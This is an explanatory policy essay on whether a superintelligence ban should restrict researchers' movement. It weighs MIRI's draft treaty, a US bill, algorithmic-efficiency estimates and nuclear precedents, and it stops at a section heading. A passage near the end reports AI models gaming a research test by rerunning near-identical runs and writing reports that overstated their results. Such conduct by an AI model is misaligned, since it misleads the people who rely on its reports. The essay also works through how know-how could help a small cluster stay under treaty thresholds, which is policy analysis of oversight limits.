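# Limits on AI researchers working in states outside a superintelligence ban

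## What a superintelligence ban would ask of AI researchers

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Some AI researchers and politicians want governments to agree not to build it, and to stop anyone else from building it, at least until somebody can show how to do so safely. States that joined such a ban would be participant states, and the rest would be non-participant states. The ban would also end many AI scientists' current work, and some of them might take their knowledge to a country where that work was still legal.

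Governments have faced this problem before with rocket engineers, nuclear physicists and chip designers. They have made scientists ask permission before leaving, licensed the sharing of technical knowledge, outlawed certain work wherever a person does it, and hired or paid scientists to keep them from working for rivals. They can also control equipment instead of people. Which of these measures, if any, would suit a superintelligence ban depends first on what the ban would contain.

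No treaty banning superintelligence exists. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In November 2025, four of its staff published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), which contains a draft agreement, article by article, and a commentary on precedents.

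### Training runs, chips and research

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They want this because nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be a far greater risk than governments accept in any other field.

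The draft limits training, the computation that turns data into a working AI model, and measures it by the total number of arithmetic operations. Participant states would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an official list. Smaller runs would need no approval. The ceiling is deliberately low. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

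Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from very few factories, so inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding and monitoring them. Under the draft, any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. This helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so the largest unmonitored cluster would have to run at full speed for two years to reach 10^24 operations.

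That margin shrinks as training methods improve, which is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed to train an AI to a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, the two-year run on sixteen chips would take under three months after two years of progress, and about nine days after four. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is feasible and consider morally undesirable in any case.

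Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another such jump might come with little warning. A quite different approach to AI might also start to work and need far less computing power from the outset. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that it is unavoidable here.

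Article VIII of the draft accordingly creates a category of restricted research, which covers work that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification of the agreement. It takes in:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or far cheaper to train;
- methods for training outside monitored facilities, or for slipping under the thresholds;
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips;
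- better designs for those chips.

An international technical body would sort this research into "Controlled" work, which could continue under monitoring, and "Banned" work. AI research for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, climate modelling or materials science, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. If delay posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could change these limits immediately. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China, the first members of the agreement's executive council, both agreed to keep it.

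### States outside the ban, and talent flight

A halt by the leading countries alone would not last. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China both paused without wider enforcement, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

In a later post on countries that refuse to join, the MIRI Technical Governance Team described the difficulties in more detail. A non-participant state might build superintelligence, or keep improving algorithms and chips so that building it took ever smaller clusters. A participant might secretly move forbidden research there. Firms in non-participant states, free of compliance costs, would undercut firms in participant states, which would then lobby their governments against taking part. The coalition would also have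 to pay to monitor every non-participant, including harmless ones.

The team argues that talent flight "exacerbates all these other problems" because few people can advance frontier AI. If even a handful of them relocate, AI programmes in non-participant states gain capability out of proportion to the number who moved. The team thinks participant governments will therefore worry, rightly, that free movement costs them talent and gives other states dangerous expertise.

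The post gives no example or figure to show how much a handful of people would add. Of its two worries, the loss at home matters much less than the gain abroad, because a country that has stopped frontier research has less use for frontier researchers, apart from those it needs for inspections and safety work. The gain abroad is uncertain on the MIRI Technical Governance Team's own premises. The team writes in the same post that many of the dangers from outsiders are "moot if they simply don't have the chips", and a state short of chips would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's advantage. The case for limiting people therefore depends on what a few experts could do with little computing power.

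### What the draft would require of people

Most of the duties in Article VIII fall on states. A participant state may not conduct banned research and must prevent any entity in its jurisdiction from conducting it. The state also may not assist, encourage or share such research. Under the draft, this includes funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, providing controlled tools or chips, and facilitating collaboration. For academics, the restrictions would therefore apply to supervising doctoral students, teaching seminars and publishing conference papers on banned research, as well as conducting it.

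Scher and colleagues use an example to explain why the list is long. A company in one country hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. Each of the three states would have to stop the part that happens on its own territory. A rule about who may leave a country would not cover this case, because the employee never crosses a border.

Within countries that join the ban, Scher and colleagues would start by restricting publication and funding. They write that most researchers "want to be law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens", so putting the work outside accepted norms might deter many of them before anyone is prosecuted.

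To check compliance under Article IX, each participant state would assign an agency to keep in touch with researchers working close to the restricted fields, tell them where the boundaries are, and penalise those who cross them. The agency would also give scientists a secure way to report forbidden improvements they discover by accident. Penalties would have to be proportionate to the violation but heavy enough to deter. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that states might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

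For verification between states, the same article offers three tools:

- interviews with researchers, which American and Chinese officials would conduct and which the researcher's home state could oversee;
- monitoring of researchers' employment status;
- auditors from the United States and China, stationed inside organisations that pose a high risk, such as former AI laboratories.

The technical body could adopt these measures, but the draft does not require any of them. The interviews and employment monitoring would cover people who previously worked on restricted topics as well as those now in neighbouring fields, so a researcher who had quit AI would still be covered. Scher and colleagues think this is workable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

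Article X protects employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report credible information in good faith about violations such as a hidden data centre or a prohibited training run. The protection extends to their families and close associates. Participant states would have to prevent retaliation through dismissal, blacklisting, prosecution, visa cancellation or "restriction of movement". Confidentiality agreements could not bind a whistleblower. States would offer asylum, safe-conduct travel documents and help with transit.

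Here the draft protects a researcher's freedom to cross a border. If a government also made researchers ask permission to travel, a whistleblower would have to explain the journey to the government whose conduct was in question. Any exit rule alongside Article X would need an exemption that a frightened person could use without saying why they were leaving.

### Rules that travel with the researcher

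In its post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team interprets the duty not to assist more broadly than the wording of Article VIII. It says the duty goes "with people and organizations", so it would be unlawful for participant states "and their persons" to fund, host, teach or otherwise enable banned research anywhere. This describes a conduct ban, which forbids a person to do certain work anywhere in the world but leaves them free to travel.

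Article VIII binds states, and it reaches private people through each state's duty to police its own jurisdiction. International law allows a state to apply its criminal law to its citizens abroad, so "jurisdiction" can include what they do there, but the article does not require a state to read it that way. A drafter who wants the rule to keep applying to scientists who go to a non-participant state should say so in the text.

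To back the rule, the team says that people who do dangerous AI research "need to know they risk being arrested", even if they have moved to a non-participant state to escape the restrictions. They would mainly risk arrest when they came home or passed through a participant state, because a non-participant has no duty under the agreement to hand anyone over. Researchers with sensitive industry knowledge "should be discouraged from traveling to rogue states", though the post does not specify how. The team notes that the US government already discourages such travel by employees of important scientific research offices. The interviews and embedded auditors of Article IX would help expose secret relocations. The coalition would also pay for placements in safer research for former AI developers, so a non-participant state would have to offer more to recruit them.

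An earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is somewhat harder on researchers. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Under Article IX, verification could include monitoring the "employment status and whereabouts" of past and present researchers. Scher and colleagues kept "employment status" but dropped "whereabouts."

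The book's version also has a wider restricted category. It covers all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and any improvement to frontier methods that makes AI more capable or more efficient to develop, deploy or use. Its Article VIII also lacks the later draft's explicit permission for work on particular applications. More people would therefore face a more intrusive form of monitoring.

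The treaty on If Anyone Builds It contains no general exit control, meaning a rule that bars people from leaving a country or requires them to get official permission first. The articles on research and researchers in the November draft contain none either, and the later post only discourages travel. Both texts list visa bans among the ways to put pressure on a state, but those govern entry. The closest thing to a control on movement is the monitoring of researchers' whereabouts, which would let them go anywhere but keep the authorities informed. A government could use these records to enforce an exit control of its own, and Scher and colleagues themselves count the tracking of researchers among the elements open to authoritarian abuse.

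### Where the politics stands

As of early December 2026, no state has agreed to a superintelligence ban. The closest American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. Congress has not passed it.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported that the pause would cover systems trained on 10^25 operations or more, ten times MIRI's ceiling, and that violators could face up to 20 years in prison. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, the bill's endorsers included some people whose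 work it would interrupt, among them a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind.

Cappelletti also thought the bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress of the time. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Casar has since suggested a narrower "skinny bill" for the new Congress, aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI.

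The full text is public as Senate bill S. 5493. According to a critical article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill's central provision prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows any of six "precursor" traits, beginning with the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Criminal penalties extend to reckless violations. The article argues that today's models, as the bill's sponsors describe them, would be banned. For a researcher who might move, it matters more that this provision covers AI systems and doesn't mention teaching or publishing, both of which Article VIII of the MIRI draft names.

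The published summaries do not settle whether the bill would apply to an American who did the banned work in another country. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own outline, provides penalties for "any person or entity" that attempts to violate the ban, but does not specify where that person must be. It addresses development abroad through international agreements, coordination with allies, and policies such as export controls. American courts generally presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, so "any person or entity" is weak evidence that the ban would apply overseas. Anyone using the bill as a model would need to check S. 5493 for an express clause on conduct abroad.

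The gap would matter a good deal, because a ban in one country would leave every other country outside it. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would have the new department work with the State Department to seek one. That same week, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

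### The kinds of limit on offer

The drafts combine several instruments that a legislator could adopt separately. One is a knowledge licence, a rule that bars sharing controlled technical information with certain people without a permit. The best-known example is the American "deemed export" rule, which Scher and colleagues cite as a ready-made tool. It treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Another instrument is denial recruitment, which means hiring or resettling scientists mainly to keep them from working for a rival. The MIRI commentary cites the precedent of Project Overcast, also called Operation Paperclip, in which the United States hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War.

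| Limit | What it controls | What it leaves to the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Exit control | Whether a person may leave the country | Remote work for foreign employers, unless another rule forbids it |
| Knowledge licence | Who may receive controlled technical information | Travel, and any work that shares no controlled information |
| Conduct ban | What work a person may do, anywhere in the world | Travel, residence abroad and all other work |
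| Denial recruitment or pay | Who employs the scientist, by means of an offer | The choice to refuse the offer |
| No limit on people | Chips, training runs and facilities only | Where to live, whom to work for and what to share |

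## Judging how much a researcher who moves can carry

Anyone drafting a ban must first decide whether to limit people at all, since a coalition can control chips, training runs and data centres without restricting where anyone lives. Limiting people as well makes sense only if a researcher who moves can give a non-participant state something it could not get nearly as soon from published papers, downloadable models or its own graduates.

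### How many people could make a difference

The argument for a limit begins with how few people do frontier work. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000. They counted 2,708 contributors credited on six models, from 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5 to 168 for Kimi K2, a Chinese model. They then raised the estimate because Anthropic, xAI and some other companies publish too little to count. They also think a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical. Their evidence is a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the huge computing budget a frontier model needs.

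These numbers are uncertain. A contributor list includes people who did a small part of the work as well as those who led it. Scher (2025) put the technical staff of top AI companies at only 1,000 or 2,000 in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, which came out three months before the MIRI draft. Luan's figure is one employer's opinion about whom to trust with a budget, and nobody has published the names of the people it includes.

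The choice of group changes what a government would have to do.

| Group | Estimated size | Basis | What a limit would involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| People one lab head would trust to build a frontier model | Under 150 | Luan's estimate | Individual offers or orders, and agreement on who belongs on the list |
| Technical staff of top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists, rounded up | A casework office that relies on employers' records |
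| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Estimated attendance | A mass system that covers many students and academics |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Company headcounts | Checks on a huge workforce, most of which has no critical knowledge |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Users of AI software sites and online courses | A rule for an entire profession |

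If Luan is right, a limit on all 5,000 technical staff would restrict more than thirty people for each critical one, and a limit on everyone who attends the big conferences would restrict more than 450. A narrower rule would be fairer, but airport officials need a test they can apply, and job titles don't show who is critical. Past employment at a named company is easy to check, but a rule based on it would restrict engineers who worked only on billing systems and miss gifted academics. For hardware, Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring companies instead of individuals, since no small group could build a chip factory alone.

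DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art when it was released, had 199 listed authors. A state would therefore need many more specialists than a few defectors, though not thousands. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's warning about talent flight is most plausible for a country that already has a competent team and lacks only experience at the frontier.

### Sixteen chips and two years of know-how

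The argument also depends on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to train an AI to a given level of ability. Better methods need fewer chips, so a researcher who knows them can make up for some missing chips.

Suppose a group in a non-participant state has sixteen H100 chips, the most the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored in a participant state. Each chip can perform about 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume the group gets 40% of that speed. The cluster then performs 16 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4, or about 6.3 × 10^15, operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 operations, the draft's limit, takes about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years for the same cluster because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, and 50% of the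 chips' full speed, settings they call "realistic but optimistic".

The group now gains a researcher who knows methods two years ahead of its own. If efficiency improves threefold a year, two years of progress cut the computation needed by a factor of nine. The group can then use 1.1 × 10^23 operations to build a model that would otherwise have taken 10^24, and the run takes about seven months.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which much of the policy literature uses. For instance, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the figure to calculate that a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. That paper adds that hardware performance per dollar also grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year.

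Some later work gives a similar rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found efficiency gains of around threefold a year, although it used the prices of running finished models rather than the cost of training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, cites that result alongside a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

Studies that look directly for newer models matching older ones with less training computation find much faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports reductions of twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, though according to the paper the method is quite unreliable because the data are so thin. The research group Epoch AI says in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the training computation needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year,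 "possibly even ten times or more". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates an even faster fall, with the requirement halving every two months.

| Annual gain | Source | Gain over two years | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5 years |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 9× | 7 months |
| 4× | Amodei's guess | 16× | Just under 4 months |
| 10× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 100× | 18 days |
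| 60× | MIRI | 3,600× | 12 hours |

Tenfold is a reasonable replacement for the old threefold figure, and it cuts the run to under three weeks. The sixtyfold figure is a poor guide to what one person could bring. It is based on the cheapest model to reach each level of ability, so it reflects everything that helps a latecomer catch up, including better training data. Some of that data may be text written by stronger models, which a group can collect without hiring anybody.

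The result depends heavily on how far ahead the newcomer is. If the newcomer is only six months ahead of the public research the group could read, the tenfold rate cuts five years to about nineteen months, and the threefold rate cuts it to just under three years. The example also assumes one person knows all the improvements of the period, when in practice that knowledge is spread across hundreds of people in competing companies.

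The table also assumes that the methods work as well on sixteen chips as on sixteen thousand, and there is good reason to doubt this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) broke the progress of 2017 to 2023 into separate innovations. By its extrapolation, most of the gain could come from two of them: the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Both save more computation in larger training runs. The computing budgets of leading models grew about fourfold a year over the period, so some of the apparent progress from new ideas may have come from growing budgets. If so, a group with sixteen chips would save much less than the table suggests.

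The example is better evidence that a researcher who moves could help a group stay under a treaty's thresholds than that the researcher could help it build superintelligence. Models trained with around 10^24 operations were slightly below the state of the art in August 2025, and Scher and colleagues chose that ceiling because they did not expect such models to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take.

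Few groups would start from nothing. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and the developers of many had released the weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, for anyone to download. A group with sixteen chips could train such a model further, up to the draft's limit of 10^23 operations, in six months without any imported know-how. A recruit skilled at improving existing models might therefore be more useful than one who knew how to train a new one.

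The number of chips a state has matters at least as much as the researcher it recruits. The limit inside participant states is sixteen chips, but a non-participant could keep whatever it already owned. With 1,000 H100s, it could perform 10^24 operations in about a month without outside help.

### Controlling chips and leaving people alone

On one view, the coalition should therefore focus entirely on chips, training runs and facilities, and not limit people at all. Chips are physical objects that a few companies make. By Scher and colleagues' account, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the essential lithography machines. Scher guesses that about three factories produce all the processors for AI chips, so inspectors could track everything that leaves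 them. The MIRI draft would set a presumption against selling AI chips to non-participants. Chips also wear out, so a state that cannot buy new ones slowly loses the ability to train large models, whichever researchers it has hired.

Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much power. Scher points out that one H100 draws about as much power as an average home, so 50,000 of them draw as much as a sizeable town. Inspectors may also be able to limit what chips do without watching every user. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange results and need very fast connections to do so, while running a finished model works with much slower ones. Slow cables between groups of chips would therefore allow ordinary use but make large training runs inefficient.

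Chips matter to research as well as to training, because researchers have to test their ideas. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a member of a University of Chicago team describes the team's review of past advances and the small tests it ran. The team found that the largest advances needed large amounts of computation to develop and validate. A brilliant researcher in a country with few chips might therefore have the right idea but be unable to confirm it.

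Cotra's post *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) treats researchers' labour and computing power for experiments as about equally important to the discovery of better methods. In a simple model with this weighting, the rate of discovery varies with the square root of each. A state with one-hundredth of a leading company's experimental computing power would need a hundred times the labour to keep up. If five foreign experts joined the state's team of 200, and each was worth ten ordinary members, the rate of discovery would rise by about 12%. The equal weighting is an assumption, but in any similar model a few arrivals would have only a modest effect on new discoveries.

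Another argument for restricting only chips is that much of the knowledge has already spread. Restricting researchers cannot take back the papers on the transformer or the models that thousands of users have downloaded. A rule about chips also spares the government from deciding which scientists are dangerous.

The best reply is that recruits bring knowledge with them, while the square-root model covers only what they would discover after they arrive. If the most valuable methods took enormous experiments to find, a state without chips could never have found them itself, but a recruit who saw the results can describe them. The recruit also knows which promising ideas failed, so the new employer can avoid trying them again. The Chicago team's finding therefore implies both that a chip-poor state is worse at research and that a person who has seen the results of large experiments is more valuable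 to it. How much more valuable depends on whether those results still help at small scale, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives reason to doubt.

Publication would also reveal less after a ban came into force, because Article VIII of the MIRI draft would stop participants from publishing banned research. Old papers would stay available, but the newest methods would exist mainly in company files and in the memories of former employees. Limits on where researchers can work would therefore protect more knowledge than they would today, when a rival can often wait a few months for the paper.

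Chip controls are also weakest against small clusters, where know-how would help most. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be very hard to find. Better algorithms could undo a limit on computation alone, which is a good argument for stopping the research inside participant states. This argument supports limiting researchers' movement only if they would otherwise continue the work elsewhere with enough equipment to make progress.

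### What earlier movers carried

In at least one case, a single person made a great difference. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in Amsterdam from 1972 to 1975 for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He translated documents about the newest German design and spent time inside the enrichment plant at Almelo. In December 1975 he went to Pakistan on leave and did not come back. He had copied centrifuge designs and knew which European firms made the parts, which was just as useful. Pakistan was enriching uranium by 1978 and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

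Khan's knowledge would have been of little use without equipment. Pakistan bought special steel tubes from a Dutch firm and electrical inverters from a British one, when export lists did not cover many of the components. Supporters of chips-only control can reasonably call this a failure to control hardware, though supporters of limits on people can answer that Pakistan knew what to order because of Khan. A rule against Dutch scientists leaving the Netherlands would have made no difference, since he was a foreigner returning home, but stricter limits on which documents he could see would have been more effective.

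Khan later sold the technology to other countries, and Libya's experience suggests that designs and parts are not enough by themselves. From the late 1990s Libya bought centrifuges, components and a warhead design from his network, but it still had no working enrichment plant when it abandoned its weapons programme in December 2003.

Part of what Libya lacked was tacit knowledge, skill that is learned by doing and is hard to write down. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories. The designers relied on judgement built up over years, for instance about how far to trust a computer simulation, and newcomers acquired it by working beside experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at how long later nuclear powers took to build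 a first bomb. If written information were enough, those countries should have been much faster than the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and still took until 1949. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, yet Britain took from 1947 to 1952. The comparison is imperfect because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium.

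A limit on individual researchers works best on tacit skill that one person can carry and no document can replace. If everything useful fits in a file, stopping the person achieves little, because someone can send the file abroad instead. If the skill belongs to a large team, one member carries only a fragment, and a state would have to attract a whole group, as the United States did with German rocket engineers. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that tacit skill could disappear if nobody practised it, and that nuclear weapons might in effect be uninvented as a result. By the same reasoning, former AI researchers would be most useful to a non-participant state in the first few years of a ban.

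Migrants can also make public knowledge more useful. In *Immigration and Ideas* (2015), the economist Ina Ganguli studied scientists who moved to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. After the scientists arrived, American researchers cited their Soviet-era papers more often than comparable papers by others. The effect was strongest for high-impact papers and for those that Americans could already obtain before the move. This weakens the claim that movement hardly matters once a method is in print. However, citations only measure attention, and the migrants joined well-equipped American universities, which a state short of chips could not offer.

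AI methods are probably easier to transfer than those of weapons design, because training code can be copied exactly, small experiments give results within hours, and the work doesn't require refined plutonium. But someone who has a written method still has work to do. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a recent test in which Epoch AI gave an AI model the full text of a paper on a new training technique and asked it to match the paper's results. The model fell short. People might have done better, but the result is at least some evidence against the idea that a published description is all anyone needs.

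### Where AI researchers train and work

A limit on researchers also does little if the other state can train its own experts, as China has done. For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution at Stanford University traced the careers of more than 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's main technical papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China.

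No American restriction on departures could have kept the first group from working for DeepSeek. The study counts authors without measuring what each contributed, so it leaves open whether the returners supplied something essential. The Chinese government evidently believes the staff know something worth keeping, since some have reportedly had to hand in their passports. DeepSeek also had hardware, and reported training its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. That is 128 times as many chips as the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored.

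China is unusual because of its size and its universities, and it would have to be a founding member of the coalition MIRI proposes. The states left outside would mostly be smaller, and a rich country with few graduates of its own would depend much more on foreign recruits than China does. The DeepSeek study is therefore strong evidence against limits aimed at a large scientific power, but only weak evidence about how limits would affect a small country.

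Broader migration data suggest that top AI researchers had become less mobile even before a ban was a serious proposal. *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024), by the Chicago think tank MacroPolo, examines researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the top-tier researchers at the 2022 conference, 47% had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States. About 42% were working outside the country where they earned it, down from 55% in 2019. The 2022 figures are now four years old.

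*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), a follow-up by Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, looked at 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 of them were still at American institutions, though relations between China and the United States had worsened over those years.

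Those people stayed while they had well-paid work in their field. A ban would take that work away and might leave a state outside the ban as the only place to do it, so past migration rates probably understate how tempted researchers would be to move. The rates do show whom a limit would mostly affect. Many of the best researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, and for them leaving would often mean going home.

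### When AI systems do the research

All these estimates assume that people do the research, and that is becoming less true. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluation group METR, examined how much AI was speeding up work at one of the leading developers. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks on internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

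The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times if the comparison includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that the help to individual researchers must be much larger than twofold. Progress comes partly from growing computing power, so a doubling of the overall pace of progress means researchers are discovering better methods two to three times as fast. Their labour is only one of the inputs to discovery, so under the square-root assumption it must have become four to nine times as productive. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate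 to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

AI systems still do poorly when they have to find a new method by themselves. Owen and Bye describe a test in which Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique and gave each 3,000 hours of chip time. Their results were compared with those of a recent human method that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. Sol's best effort achieved 15% of the human method's gain once the testers allowed for its slower training, and seems to have relied on older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their reports made the results look better than they were. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training did better but still did not match it.

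*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar failure. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer the central question of each of two unpublished papers, and those papers' authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both attempts.

These findings are compatible if AI now does much of the well-specified work while people still choose what to try and decide which results to believe. A state outside the ban would then need fewer engineers, so losing most of the 5,000 technical staff to it would matter less. But a researcher with good judgement could direct AI systems that do the work of a large team, which would make losing one of the critical few more serious. If a government wants a limit at all, this favours a very narrow one over a broad one.

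On Cotra's simple model, a non-participant state with as many researchers as a leading company but one-hundredth of its experimental computing power would discover new methods at a tenth of the company's rate if neither used AI. If AI made the state's researchers ten times as productive and the company still had no AI help, the state's rate would rise to about a third of the company's. That is a large gain, but the state would have to use some of its scarce chips to run the AI, which the model leaves out.

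The METR assessment also contains indirect evidence that researchers who move take useful knowledge with them. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company has a commercial interest in secrecy and may be overcautious. Still, it evidently thinks that a few pages about its methods could help a competitor, and its employees know much more than that.

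Scher concedes that tracking a few thousand people is useful only while people do most of the research. Once AI does it, inspectors have to find out whether anyone is running a capable model on AI research, which he thinks is much harder. A government that limits researchers' movement should therefore give the rule an expiry date and renew it only if people still do most of the research. Scher and colleagues also mention that the coalition could stop non-participants from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. This might eventually do more than a rule about researchers, though it would not block access to models that anyone can already download.

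## Requiring permission to leave: the Cold War record

A government could keep AI researchers out of non-participant states by requiring them to get permission before going abroad. The Soviet Union required this of its whole population, and for years at a time it refused to let people who knew secrets leave. The United States had no exit visa, but in the early 1950s it barred about 150 Chinese nationals from leaving because of their technical skills. One of them, Qian Xuesen, later led China's missile programme.

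### Applying to leave the Soviet Union

A Soviet citizen needed both a foreign passport and an exit visa to go abroad. *Implementation of the Final Act of the Conference on Security and Cooperation* (1977), by the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, describes how people applied. The commission, a US government body, monitored compliance with the Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 agreement in which 35 states promised to ease travel and help families reunite. Its staff surveyed 1,035 recent emigrants from the Soviet Union, 90% of them Jews. Everyone surveyed had managed to leave, so the results understate how often officials refused.

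An applicant first needed an invitation from relatives abroad, because the authorities treated emigration as a way of reuniting families. The applicant took the invitation, a written autobiography and seven other kinds of document to the Office of Visas and Registration (OVIR), part of the Ministry of Internal Affairs.

The document from the workplace often caused the most trouble. Until 1976 it was a character reference in which the director, the trade union secretary and the Communist Party secretary had to give their opinions on the applicant's departure and sign. People who wanted to leave therefore had to tell their workplace before they applied. The government then said it had replaced the reference with a plain work certificate, which needed the same three signatures. Among emigrants who left before the Helsinki agreement, 96% had needed the full reference, and 32% of those who left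 later still needed it. Some employers would sign only if the applicant resigned. When Arkady Tsinober, a professor of magnetic hydrodynamics in Riga, requested his reference in October 1975, his employer asked him to give up his post.

Institutes and factories that handled secrets also had a First Department, a security office with ties to the KGB, the Soviet security service. It controlled access to classified documents, so the state had a record of who had seen them. Applicants could not easily challenge that record, because OVIR usually gave its refusals orally, often without a reason, and no court would review them.

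### Secrecy without an end date

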